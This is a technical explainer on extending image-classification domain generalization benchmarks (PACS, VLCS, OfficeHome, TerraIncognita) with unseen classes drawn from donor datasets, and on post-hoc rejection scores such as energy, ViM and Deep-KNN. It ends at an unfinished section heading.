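# Testing image classifiers on unseen classes in new domains: extending PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita

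## What does a closed-set domain generalization benchmark test, and what does it leave out?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from several sources or styles so that it works on data from a source or style absent from training. For image classifiers, researchers mostly study this problem with benchmarks that change the look of the pictures but keep the same classes.

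Suppose a classifier is trained on photos, paintings and sketches of seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. It can correctly label a cartoon of a dog, even though the style is new, because "dog" is one of its possible answers. It can't correctly label a cartoon of an apple, because its final layer produces one score for each of the seven classes, and it returns the class with the highest score. Dog is a known class, meaning that it has labelled training images, while apple is an unseen class, which has none. The standard domain generalization benchmarks are closed-set, meaning that they test classifiers only on images of known classes, such as the cartoon dog.

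### The task and the test procedure

A domain is a group of images that share a style, origin or location, such as sketches, photos from one collection, or pictures from one wildlife camera. Researchers train a classifier on images from the source domains and test it on images from a target domain left out of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define each domain as a probability distribution over image-label pairs. The learner receives labelled samples from the source domains and has to predict well on another domain from which it receives no data. This differs from unsupervised domain adaptation, where the learner also gets unlabelled images from the target domain. Without target data, a method has to assume that something stays constant across domains. The problem statement usually includes one such assumption, that all domains share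 the same classes, which makes the test closed-set. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, number the classes from 1 to C and assume the same numbering in every domain.

By 2020, dozens of competing algorithms had been tested under conditions too different for a fair comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore released DomainBed, a software suite that runs every algorithm on the same data sets in the same way. It uses leave-one-domain-out testing, so a data set with four domains takes four rounds. In each round, the classifier trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth, with a different domain as the target each time. The benchmark result is the average of the four target accuracies.

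Within a round, DomainBed splits every domain 80/20. The classifier trains on the larger parts of the source domains, and the suite does this 20 times per algorithm with randomly drawn settings (learning rate, batch size and so on). Somebody then has to pick one of the 20 classifiers, a step known as model selection, and it is harder than it sounds. The natural choice would be the classifier that does best on the target domain, but the target domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways out:

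- Pool the 20% parts of the source domains into one validation set and keep the classifier with the highest accuracy there.
- Hold out each source domain in turn, average the accuracies on the held-out domains, and retrain with the best settings on all of them.
- Select on target images after all, with a limit of 20 looks. They call this the oracle method and do not accept it as valid benchmarking.

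The first method did better than the second on several data sets, but it assumes that source and target images are alike, which is in doubt. On TerraIncognita, a wildlife benchmark, a plain baseline classifier reached 47.2% accuracy when selected on source-domain validation images and 52.7% when selected with the oracle. So a good part of the difficulty comes from not knowing which classifier to keep. Rejecting inputs will raise the same problem, since any cut-off also has to be chosen using source images.

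The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the source images and minimizes the training error over all of them. Under each of the three selection methods, none of eight more elaborate algorithms beat ERM's average accuracy over seven data sets by more than one percentage point.

### The four benchmarks

This report covers four of DomainBed's seven data sets. The counts and accuracies in the table come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The accuracies are for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM and selected using validation images from the source domains.

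| Benchmark | Domains | Images | Classes | What changes between domains | ERM accuracy on target domains (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 | style of depiction | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 | photo collection | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real-world | 15,588 | 65 | style and background | 67.5% |
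| TerraIncognita | camera locations 38, 43, 46 and 100 | 24,788 | 10 | place: background, lighting, camera | 47.2% |

**PACS** has the seven classes of the opening example. Li and colleagues built it because they found the photo-only benchmarks of the time too easy. They compared the average network features of source and target domains and found a clearly larger gap in PACS than in VLCS, whose images were hard to sort by domain. They chose the seven classes by keeping only the categories shared by Caltech256, Sketchy, TU-Berlin and Google Images. The domains share a class list because of how they assembled the dataset, and cartoons and sketches in general need not be limited to those classes.

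**VLCS** is named after its four photo collections and uses the five classes they share: bird, car, chair, dog and person (*Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization*, 2021). All the images are photographs, but the collectors chose and framed them differently. ERM averaged 77.4%, but its scores varied widely by target domain, with 97.6% on Caltech101 and 63.3% on LabelMe.

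Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) collected **OfficeHome** for *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which addresses the easier setting with unlabelled target images. Its 65 classes are everyday objects found in offices and homes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the product domain shows objects without a background and the real-world domain shows them photographed with a regular camera, while the art domain mixes sketches, paintings and ornamentation. PACS treats sketches and paintings as separate domains, while OfficeHome combines them, so the benchmark designer partly decides what counts as a new domain.

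**TerraIncognita** consists of images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) introduced the original set, which has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes and a label for empty frames. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a network can learn it along with the animal. Their classifier misclassified 20.83% of images from locations it had trained on and 41.08% of images from new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The overall mix of classes was similar at old and new locations, so Beery et al. thought it was unlikely to explain the gap.

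DomainBed uses a smaller version that keeps ten classes and, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), the four locations with the most images. One of the ten classes appears to be "empty". *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) gave models ten possible answers for TerraIncognita images: bird, bobcat, cat, coyote, dog, empty, opossum, rabbit, raccoon and squirrel. It also includes a worked case of an "empty" image from location 100. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) uses the same ten choices.

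That leaves nine animal classes. The tenth, "empty", is a known class and the correct answer for a frame without an animal. It does not mean "an unrecognized animal", so a classifier that answers "empty" to a picture of a deer has made an ordinary mistake, even if the answer looks a little like a refusal. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates on a version of Terra Incognita with 16 classes, so its results and DomainBed's come from different tests.

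Researchers disagree about how realistic these tasks are. Li and colleagues argue that sketches and some styles of art are scarce by nature, so a classifier for them has to learn from photos. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply, in effect, that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals or street scenes from different cities as better tests. Of the four benchmarks, TerraIncognita is the closest to a practical task.

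### Two kinds of shift

In all four benchmarks, the target images look different from the source images but the classes stay the same, which is a covariate shift. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) describe domain generalization as the attempt to do well under covariate shift with an unchanged set of labels. Statisticians often use "covariate shift" more strictly, and also require that the same image would get the same label in either domain, which probably holds here. In the original Terra Incognita set, however, more changes than the images, since the animals occur in different proportions at every camera location.

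The other kind, semantic shift, occurs when test images belong to classes that were absent from training. A photo of an apple is a semantic shift for the seven-class classifier, which was trained on many photos but no apples. The cartoon apple combines both shifts.

The common term "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which means only that something differs from the training data, blurs this distinction. A cartoon dog differs in domain, a photographed apple in class, a cartoon apple in both, and all three are OOD. If the purpose is to raise an alarm at anything unusual, one word may be enough. Domain generalization has a different purpose. As Müller and colleagues point out, nearly every image in the target domain is OOD because of its domain, and a system that rejected them all would have given up on the task. The wanted behaviour depends on the class:

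| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | photo of a dog: classify | cartoon of a dog: classify |
| **Unseen class** | photo of an apple: reject | cartoon of an apple: reject |

The right-hand column is the hard one. The system has to overlook the unfamiliar style in the upper cell and still notice the unfamiliar object in the lower one, and both images are a long way from anything it trained on. (In practice one might also want it to reject a cartoon dog that it would misclassify, which complicates the upper cell.)

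Closed-set benchmarks test a classifier only on classes it saw in training, using validation images from the source domains and images from a new target domain. They include no images of unseen classes in either the source domains or the new domain. An open-world extension adds such images for the new domain, taken from another data set.

Camera traps show why the bottom row matters in practice. Beery and colleagues drew all 20 locations from one region so that the species would stay the same, and left "never-before-seen species" to future work. A year later Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes collapses when biologists take a classifier to a new region, because the backgrounds are new and some species are missing from the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a wildlife recognition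 contest built around that combination, and presents its data set as the first designed to study a new region whose classes differ from those in training. The four benchmarks change the domain but keep the classes fixed. This is good experimental practice, but it means their accuracy figures apply only where no new classes appear.

### Why closed-set accuracy cannot fill the gap

Accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly. In a closed-set test, every image belongs to a known class, so accuracy depends only on how the classifier handles known classes. Two classifiers can give identical answers on all of these images and behave in opposite ways on images of unknown classes.

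Suppose the target domain holds 1,000 cartoons of known classes and two systems each classify 780 correctly. Both have a closed-set accuracy of 78%, close to ERM's 77.9% on the cartoons of PACS. If we then add 250 cartoons of apples and other unseen classes, the first system, which always answers, gets all 250 wrong, and its accuracy over the 1,250 images falls to 62.4%. The second refuses all 250 and answers the rest as before. If refusing an unseen class counts as correct, its accuracy is 82.4%. Testing on only the original 1,000 images would not reveal this 20-point difference.

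Closed-set scoring puts a system that can decline to classify an image at a disadvantage. Every test image belongs to a known class, so declining never earns a point, while a blind guess sometimes does. Developers who tune for closed-set accuracy therefore have no reason to let a classifier decline. Classifiers with high closed-set accuracy may still tend to be better at separating an unseen class, such as apples, from a known one, such as dogs, for instance because they have learned better features, but checking this requires images of unseen classes.

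The classifier also needs a way to decline to answer. Usually, the system computes a rejection score for each image, which is higher when the classifier's answer deserves less trust (Müller and colleagues call it an incompetence score), and declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold. Müller and colleagues have no target images to tune the threshold on, so they choose one that 95% of the source-domain validation images fall below.

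## How are the four benchmarks extended with classes from other data sets?

Researchers build an open-world extension by adding images of unseen classes to an existing closed-set test. They take these images from another labelled data set, the donor, so they don't have to collect and label new ones. But this is easy to do badly, because the donor's images may differ from the benchmark's in style as well as in class, there may be too few of them, and some may show objects from classes the classifier was trained on.

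### The procedure

Müller and colleagues extended all four benchmarks. Their extension of PACS, with cartoons as the target domain, shows the steps:

1. Choose a donor with classes that the benchmark lacks and, if possible, with several styles. For PACS they chose DomainNet, a larger domain generalization benchmark whose six domains are clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real and sketch.
2. Find the donor domain that looks most like the target domain. For cartoons they took clipart.
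3. Strike out every donor class that the benchmark also has. A clipart dog is no use here, because "dog" is a known class in PACS.
4. Take images from some or all of the remaining classes. Müller and colleagues used ten classes, such as alarm clock and bicycle.
5. Mix these images into the target images until they make up a chosen share of the test. The shares ran from zero to 25% of all test images.

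Training and threshold selection still use only source-domain images. Some rejection scores have their own parameters, which Müller also fits on source-domain training images in *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study. Because images of unseen classes appear only in the test, researchers can evaluate the same trained classifier on both the closed-set test and its extension. The two tests are identical when the share of unseen-class images is zero, so researchers can raise that share step by step and measure how the results change.

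The second step, matching the styles, matters most for making the test meaningful. It is meant to hold the domain fixed, so that the added images differ from the other test images only in their class. If the target images were cartoons and the added images were photos of apples, a system could pick out every apple just by detecting photos. It would score well on this test but fail on a cartoon apple.

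The third step must be done from scratch for each benchmark, because whether a class is unseen depends on the classifier. The ten classes added to PACS include alarm clock and backpack, which Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, give as examples of OfficeHome's 65 classes. A PACS classifier should reject an alarm clock, but an OfficeHome classifier should identify it, so the PACS list could not be reused for OfficeHome.

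### The four extensions

Müller and colleagues extended the four benchmarks as shown in the table below. The last column counts the distinct pools of added images, where a pool is one donor domain combined with one list of classes.

| Benchmark | Donor | Target domain → donor domain | Unseen classes | Pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | DomainNet | art → painting; cartoon → clipart; photo → "photo"; sketch → sketch | bear, bat, apple, bed, alarm clock, backpack, baseball, basketball, ambulance, bicycle | 4 |
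| VLCS | PACS | all four → photo | elephant, giraffe, guitar | 1 |
| OfficeHome | DomainNet | art → painting; clipart → clipart; product → real; real-world → real | bread, butterfly, cake, carrot, cat | 3 |
| TerraIncognita | PACS | all four → photo | elephant, giraffe, horse | 1 |

"Photo" is in quotation marks in the PACS row because DomainNet has no domain of that name. Müller and colleagues call its photographic domain "real" elsewhere in the same paper and in the OfficeHome row. "Photo" is most likely a slip, carried over from the PACS domain of that name, and Müller repeats it in the thesis. Anyone who rebuilds the extension should probably read it as "real".

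The four benchmarks have four target domains each, which gives 16 extended test domains. The added classes appear to come from only nine pools of images. All four VLCS domains receive photos of the same three classes, and so do all four TerraIncognita locations. In OfficeHome, the product and real-world domains share a pool.

Even nine overstates the number of separate tests, because the VLCS and TerraIncognita pools overlap. Both contain the elephants and giraffes from the PACS photos, and they differ only in their third class, which is guitars in one and horses in the other. Half of the 16 domains therefore depend on photos of four PACS classes. If a rejection score happens to work well on the elephants, it will look good in all eight of these domains for the same reason. Averaging over the domains won't remove this effect, although it does average over different classifiers and different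 images of known classes.

The 19 unseen classes seem to have been chosen for convenience. All ten classes added to PACS start with "a" or "b", and all five added to OfficeHome start with "b" or "c", which suggests someone read down an alphabetical list, skipping some entries. This is a reasonable way to avoid picking classes that favour a certain method. But it leaves the difficulty of the test to chance, and difficulty depends a good deal on how much an unseen class resembles a known one.

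### How well do the donors fit?

The added images should match the benchmark's own images in style, for the reason given above. How close the unseen classes are in meaning to the known ones is more a matter of choice, as long as readers know how close they are. A bear is closer to a dog than an alarm clock is, so a system that rejects alarm clocks may still classify bears as dogs. Müller prints samples of the target images and the added images side by side for all 16 domains, so readers can judge the match by eye.

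Of the four benchmarks, PACS best matches the style of its added classes. Photos are paired with photos, paintings with paintings, and cartoons with clip art. The last pair matches less closely, since clip art often shows a single object on a blank background while a cartoon may show a whole scene. Both data sets have a sketch domain, but a sketch can be anything from a few quick lines to a shaded pencil drawing. DomainNet has a separate quickdraw domain for the quick lines, and the PACS sketches may well fall between its sketch and quickdraw domains. Most of the ten added classes are far in meaning from the seven known ones. Eight are objects or vehicles, while the only known classes that aren't living things are the guitar and the house. The exceptions are the bear and, if the animal is meant, the bat. These are also the most interesting cases, because a classifier trained on dogs, horses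 and elephants has learned features such as fur and legs that respond to a bear as well.

In OfficeHome, how well the added images match the existing ones depends on the domain. The clipart and real-world domains receive clipart and photos of real-world objects, which match well. The art domain receives DomainNet's paintings, which match only part of it because it also includes sketches and ornamentation. The match is weakest in the product domain, which shows objects without a background, while the images added to it come from the same set of photos used for the real-world domain. Where these photos show a kitchen or a garden behind the object, a classifier could identify the added images from the background alone. The unseen classes are three foods and two animals, whereas the known classes are objects found in offices and homes, so no unseen class is closely related to a known one, as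 another kind of tool or container would be.

The images added to VLCS are photographs from PACS. VLCS also contains only photographs, but its four domains are separate collections that differ in how the collectors chose and framed their photos. The PACS photos come from none of these collections and cannot resemble all four at once, so in selection and framing they form a fifth domain. Among the added classes, elephants and giraffes are four-legged mammals like the known class "dog", though few people would confuse them with dogs. The guitar is not close in meaning to any of the known classes, which are bird, car, chair, dog and person.

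TerraIncognita has the worst match of style between original and added images. Its originals are camera-trap images, taken by day and by night, in which the animal may be small, blurred or half out of the frame. A PACS photo of a giraffe is an ordinary picture, taken deliberately to show the animal. It differs from a camera-trap image in almost every way, so a system could reject it without detecting the giraffe. The unseen classes are at least animals, like nine of the ten known classes. But a camera in the American Southwest is unlikely to photograph a wild elephant, so the test gives little indication of how a system would handle the unfamiliar animals that do appear there.

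The original Terra Incognita data set would have been a better source of unseen classes for TerraIncognita. Besides "empty", it has 14 animal classes and the class "car", and DomainBed's version keeps nine of the animals. The other five, which include badger, deer and fox, come from the same network of cameras, with the same kind of lighting, blur and framing. They would match the benchmark's style, but the four locations may not have recorded enough of them, since the classes dropped from a benchmark are often rare.

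### How many images does a share of 25% require?

Suppose that a target domain has N images of known classes and that unseen classes should make up a share p of the finished test. If n is the number of images to add, the finished test has N + n images, and n has to satisfy n / (N + n) = p. Solving for n gives

n = pN / (1 − p).

Müller and colleagues give p = 25% as a share of all samples, so the number of added images is a third of N, the number of known images. A test with 1,000 known images needs 333 added images. Adding 250, which is 25% of 1,000, would yield a share of only 20%.

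Divided by four, the image totals of VLCS and TerraIncognita make about 2,682 images for an average VLCS domain and 6,197 for an average TerraIncognita location. If the whole target domain goes into the test, the formula gives these numbers of added images:

| Share of unseen classes | Per 1,000 known images | Average VLCS domain | Average TerraIncognita location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 141 | 326 |
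| 10% | 111 | 298 | 689 |
| 15% | 176 | 473 | 1,094 |
| 20% | 250 | 671 | 1,549 |
| 25% | 333 | 894 | 2,066 |

Both benchmarks draw on PACS, which is small. Its 9,991 images cover four styles and seven classes, or 28 combinations. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 357, and a pool of three classes would have about 1,070 photos. The real numbers will differ, but 1,070 is a useful rough estimate.

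If the images in PACS were spread evenly over its 28 combinations of class and domain, three combinations would contain about 1,070 photos. A 25% share for an average TerraIncognita location requires about twice that many, and 1,070 would only cover a share of about 15%. There would be enough only if photos of elephants, giraffes and horses made up more than a fifth of PACS. An average VLCS domain needs 894, so an even spread would provide just enough photos of elephants, giraffes and guitars. That margin is too thin to rely on, because the photos would no longer be enough if they fell 17% short of an even spread, and larger VLCS domains need more than 894.

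There are three ways to deal with a pool that is too small:

- Use fewer known images. With 1,070 added photos, a share of 25% leaves room for 3,210 known images, about half of an average TerraIncognita location.
- Repeat the added images. Each photo would appear about twice in the average TerraIncognita test.
- Settle for a smaller share.

Müller and colleagues don't state whether they subsampled or repeated images. The choice has little effect on an average result, because a trained classifier gives the same score to the same photo every time, but it does affect how certain the result is. Repeating a photo gives the unseen classes more weight without adding new evidence about them, so treating 2,066 images as independent would make the result look more precise than it is. Using fewer known images avoids this problem, but closed-set accuracy is then measured on a different sample from the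 one in the original benchmark.

Using DomainNet as the source of new classes raises less concern. An average PACS domain needs 833 added images for them to make up 25% of the total, or about 83 from each of the ten new classes. OfficeHome needs about 260 per new class because its domains are larger and it gains only five classes.

### Different class names, same content

The third step of the procedure compares class names, but a picture usually shows more than the object it is labelled with. A picture labelled "bicycle" may also show someone riding it, and "person" is one of the seven PACS classes. If the classifier predicts "person" with high confidence, it has recognized a class it was trained on, but the test counts the prediction as a failure to reject an unseen class.

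The clearest measurement of this problem comes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes that many researchers use to train classifiers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, audited the test sets that researchers were then using to check whether ImageNet classifiers could detect unseen classes. (Maximilian Müller is not the Jens Müller of the four extensions.) They counted an image as a valid test case only if it contained no object from any known class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets, one of which was a trimmed version of another, and ignored the unclear cases.

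In three of the 12 sets, more than half of the images contained a known object. Places, a set of landscapes and other environments, had the highest share, at 59.5%. Seven more sets ranged from 20.0% to 41.6%. Only a set of plant photos (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%) were fairly clean. The plant set benefited from its narrow subject, and OpenImage-O from human labellers who had sorted its images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues separate two causes of contamination. Categorical contamination happens when a donor class is a known class under another name, or part of one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Comparing the class lists more carefully can catch these cases. Incidental contamination happens when the donor class doesn't overlap with the known classes, but a particular image also shows an object from one of them, like an aeroplane in a picture of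 the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Someone has to look at the images to find these cases.

Contamination adds noise and can also penalize the better classifier. One audited image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, but the oranges in the background do belong to one. A strong classifier recognized the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as an error. A weaker classifier wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that it was credited with rejecting the image.

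Bitterwolf and colleagues scored the same classifier before and after removing the contaminated images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known images, then measured the share of supposedly unseen images that the classifier wrongly accepted. On Species, a set of wildlife photos, removing the contaminated images lowered this share by 25.6 percentage points for a score based on the classifier's highest class probability, and by 33.2 points for one based on distance from the training images in the network's feature space. The contamination had therefore hurt the second score more, so a comparison on the uncleaned set would have misjudged the gap between the two scores. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained a known object.

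They also built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any that showed even part of a known object, along with all doubtful cases. They displayed a classifier's five best guesses next to each image as a reminder of the thousand classes. They argue that software can't do this alone when the images are meant to be difficult, because a filter good enough to clean the test would already solve the problem the test poses.

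These rates describe ImageNet test sets as they stood in 2023 and don't carry over to the four extensions. It's much easier to take a photo that contains none of the known classes when there are five or seven of them than when there are 1,000. Categorical contamination is hardly an issue, since no added class is a known class under another name. Incidental contamination is a bigger risk, mainly because PACS and VLCS both have the class "person", and people appear in photos of almost anything. At least five of the ten classes added to PACS are likely to be photographed with people: ambulance, backpack, baseball, basketball and bicycle. In VLCS the obvious risk is the guitar, since many photos of guitars show someone playing them. No single class stands out in OfficeHome, but its known classes are everyday objects of the kind found around a cake or a cat in someone's home. TerraIncognita is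 probably the cleanest of the four, because its known classes are mostly small and medium-sized American animals, which rarely appear in photos with giraffes, although a bird on an elephant's back would count as contamination.

The risk probably also varies between domains within a benchmark. A clip-art bicycle usually stands alone on a white background, while a photographed one is more likely to have a rider. If so, unseen classes would seem harder to reject in the photo domain than in the cartoon domain, for a reason unrelated to how well the classifier handles either style.

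Suppose, for illustration, that the images added to the PACS photo domain make up 25% of the test and that a tenth of them contain a person. A system that accepts those images as "person" and gets everything else right would have a false acceptance rate of 10% on the unseen classes and lose 2.5 percentage points of accuracy over the whole test. That could reverse the ranking of two systems with similar results.

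The stricter rule is better for testing rejection, because a rejection score should indicate whether the classifier is looking at something it has learned to recognize. In a picture of a bicycle and its rider, it is, since "person" is a PACS class. The argument for a looser rule is that PACS gives each image a single label for its main subject. A closed-set test already counts "person" as wrong for a picture of a horse and rider labelled "horse", and by the same convention "person" is wrong for the picture of the bicycle. That convention is reasonable if users want to know what a picture is mainly about. The stricter rule is also practical here, because an average PACS domain needs 833 added images, far fewer than Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected for NINCO.

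Objects from the unseen classes can also appear in the training images, and cleaning the test images does not fix that. A source-domain photo labelled "person" may show someone with a backpack or on a bicycle. A classifier trained on such photos has no label for backpacks, but it may have learned to treat a backpack as a sign that a person is present. It could then label a picture of a backpack on an empty floor "person". It is still correct to count this as an error, even though backpacks were not entirely new to the classifier.

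## How does a trained classifier flag an input it cannot classify?

Müller and colleagues tested nine post-hoc rejection scores, meaning scores that researchers can compute from a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier's answers stay the same, and the score only determines whether the system accepts them.

### Features and logits

An image classifier works in two stages. The first, which includes nearly all of its layers, turns the image into a list of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50). These numbers are called penultimate-layer features because the second-to-last layer produces them. One feature may respond to fur and another to wheels, but most have no such clear meaning. Images of the same class tend to have similar features.

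The last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each known class. If h is the list of features, W a table with one row of weights per class, and b a list with one constant per class, the sums are

z = Wh + b.

The entries of z are the logits, and the classifier answers with the class that has the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

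pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

These shares divide 100% among the known classes only, even though they look like probabilities. Given a picture of an apple, which is not a PACS class, a PACS classifier still divides the full 100% among its seven classes.

### Scores based on the logits

The maximum softmax score assumes that a trustworthy answer has a large share. Since higher rejection scores should mean less trust, Müller and colleagues put a minus sign in front:

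s = −maxᵢ pᵢ.

The weakness of using the largest softmax probability as a score is that it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class classifier produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one image and (8, 5, 4) for another. The first image's largest probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.936. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies every term by e⁴, which cancels, so the second image also gets 0.936. Yet the second image's logits are all higher, which often means that it contains more of the features the classifier learned to detect.

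The maximum logit score, s = −maxᵢ zᵢ, keeps this information. It is −4 for the (4, 1, 0) image and −8 for the other, so (4, 1, 0) is the more suspicious of the two. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits, the energy:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

The two energies are about −4.07 and −8.07. They are close to the maximum logit scores because the largest logit contributes most of the sum of exponentials. With seven classes, the energy can be at most log 7, or about 1.95, below the maximum logit score, so the two scores usually rank images similarly.

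Liu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 photo and a picture of a house number from another data set had maximum softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The house number differs from the training data in both class and source. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, maximum softmax wrongly accepted an average of 51.04% of images across six outside data sets, compared with 33.01% for energy.

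One argument is that training pushes down the energy of training images. This argument is incomplete, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding 4 to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss. Trained networks tend to give known classes low energy, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

The last of the logit-based scores computes the energy after clipping the features. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that images of unseen classes often produce sharp spikes in a few features, and a spike can lift a logit on its own. They cap every feature at a constant c,

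h′ = min(h, c),

and compute the logits and the energy from h′. With c = 1 and a weight of 0.5, a feature with the value 6 adds 0.5 to the logit instead of 3. They set c so that 90% of the feature values on familiar images fall below it.

When Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, clipping lowered the average share of outside images wrongly accepted from 58.41% to 31.43%. One of the four outside sets came from Places, where Bitterwolf and colleagues later found many known objects, so the comparison is more informative than the exact shares. Clipping also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original features for the answer and the clipped ones only for the score. The results depend heavily on the choice of c. When Sun and colleagues capped features at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th, the share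 of outside images wrongly accepted rose to 74.62%, which is worse than without clipping.

### Scores based on the features

The last layer discards most of the information in the features. With 2,048 features and seven classes, the features can change in at least 2,041 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that altered images heavily while changing their features only in such directions. The altered images looked nothing like the training images, but the classifier remained confident.

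Deep-KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes it, the method divides each list of features by its length, so that only its direction counts, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image. Müller and colleagues use k = 1, which gives

s = minₙ ‖ h/‖h‖ − hₙ/‖hₙ‖ ‖,

where hₙ stands for the features of training image n. They chose k = 1 because it worked slightly better on source-domain images of PACS, the only benchmark on which they checked. Deep-KNN needs no assumption about how the training features are distributed. The drawback of k = 1 is that a single odd or mislabelled training image can make a strange input look familiar.

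Virtual-logit matching (ViM), the method of Wang and colleagues, combines the features with the logits:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b drop out of the formula for the logits.
2. Find the main directions of the training features. If X is a table with one training image per row, these are the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues, and together they span the principal subspace.
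3. Split the new image's features into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it. The length of the outside part is the residual, r.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, which is the sum of the training images' highest logits divided by the sum of their residuals. The product αr is the virtual logit, which acts as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The share of the extra class is the score:

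s = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)).

ViM ranks images in the same order as αr + E, which is the energy plus a penalty for unusual features. The constant α scales the virtual logit to match the highest real logit on average over the training images. An ordinary image can therefore score close to 0.5, so the score is not the probability that the class is unseen.

A small example shows what the features add. Suppose a classifier has four features and three classes, and its logits equal the first three features, so the last layer ignores the fourth. Across the training images, the fourth feature averages 1 and the highest logit averages 8. If the principal subspace consists of the first three features, α is 8. Suppose also that the nearest training image has the features (7, 5, 4, 1).

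| Image | Features | Maximum softmax share | Energy | Deep-KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | (8, 5, 4, 1) | 0.936 | −8.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| weak response | (4, 1, 0, 1) | 0.936 | −4.07 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| unusual features | (8, 5, 4, 12) | 0.936 | −8.07 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The image with unusual features has the same logits as the ordinary one, so no score based on the logits can separate them. Clipping doesn't help either, because the spike of 12 is in a feature with zero weight. Deep-KNN and ViM both detect the spike.

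The residual alone would miss other cases. Wang and colleagues found that it did worse on iNaturalist, a set of nature photos, where detecting an unseen class requires fine distinctions between similar classes. They attribute this to the residual, which does not reflect which known class an image resembles. An unseen plant may have ordinary features for a plant, and then only the logits can show that it matches none of the known plants.

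### Density and reconstruction scores

The remaining three scores also use the features, but they summarize the training images with a statistical model instead of comparing images one by one. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average:

s = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ).

Here μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i, and S is the covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which records how widely and in which directions features spread around their class averages. Multiplying by the inverse of S measures each deviation relative to the usual spread. If two features vary independently, one typically by 4 and the other by 1, a deviation of 4 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second. The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also perturbs the image slightly and combines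 several layers. Müller and colleagues apply the distance to the penultimate layer.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own weight πₖ, centre μₖ and covariance matrix Sₖ. The score is high where the model assigns a low density:

s = −log Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ).

A mixture model is attractive for domain generalization because photos of dogs and sketches of dogs could each have a cluster, but there are hardly enough images to fit it. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while three source domains of PACS contain roughly 6,000 training images, or about 860 per class. A full matrix fitted to 860 images can't be inverted, so even a mixture with one cluster per class needs some simplification, such as treating the features as independent. The Mahalanobis score is less affected because it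 pools all the classes, but its estimate is still noisy. This may partly explain why both scores did poorly in the study.

The last score is the reconstruction error of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training features vary most around their average m. If the columns of U are those directions, the score is the length of whatever they fail to reproduce:

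s = ‖(h − m) − UUᵀ(h − m)‖.

This reconstruction error is nearly the same as the residual in ViM, but it uses a different origin and leaves out the logits. It will miss an unseen class that combines familiar features in a new way. For example, a bear may have a small reconstruction error because its fur resembles a dog's and its bulk resembles an elephant's.

### Why a new style can raise the same scores as a new class

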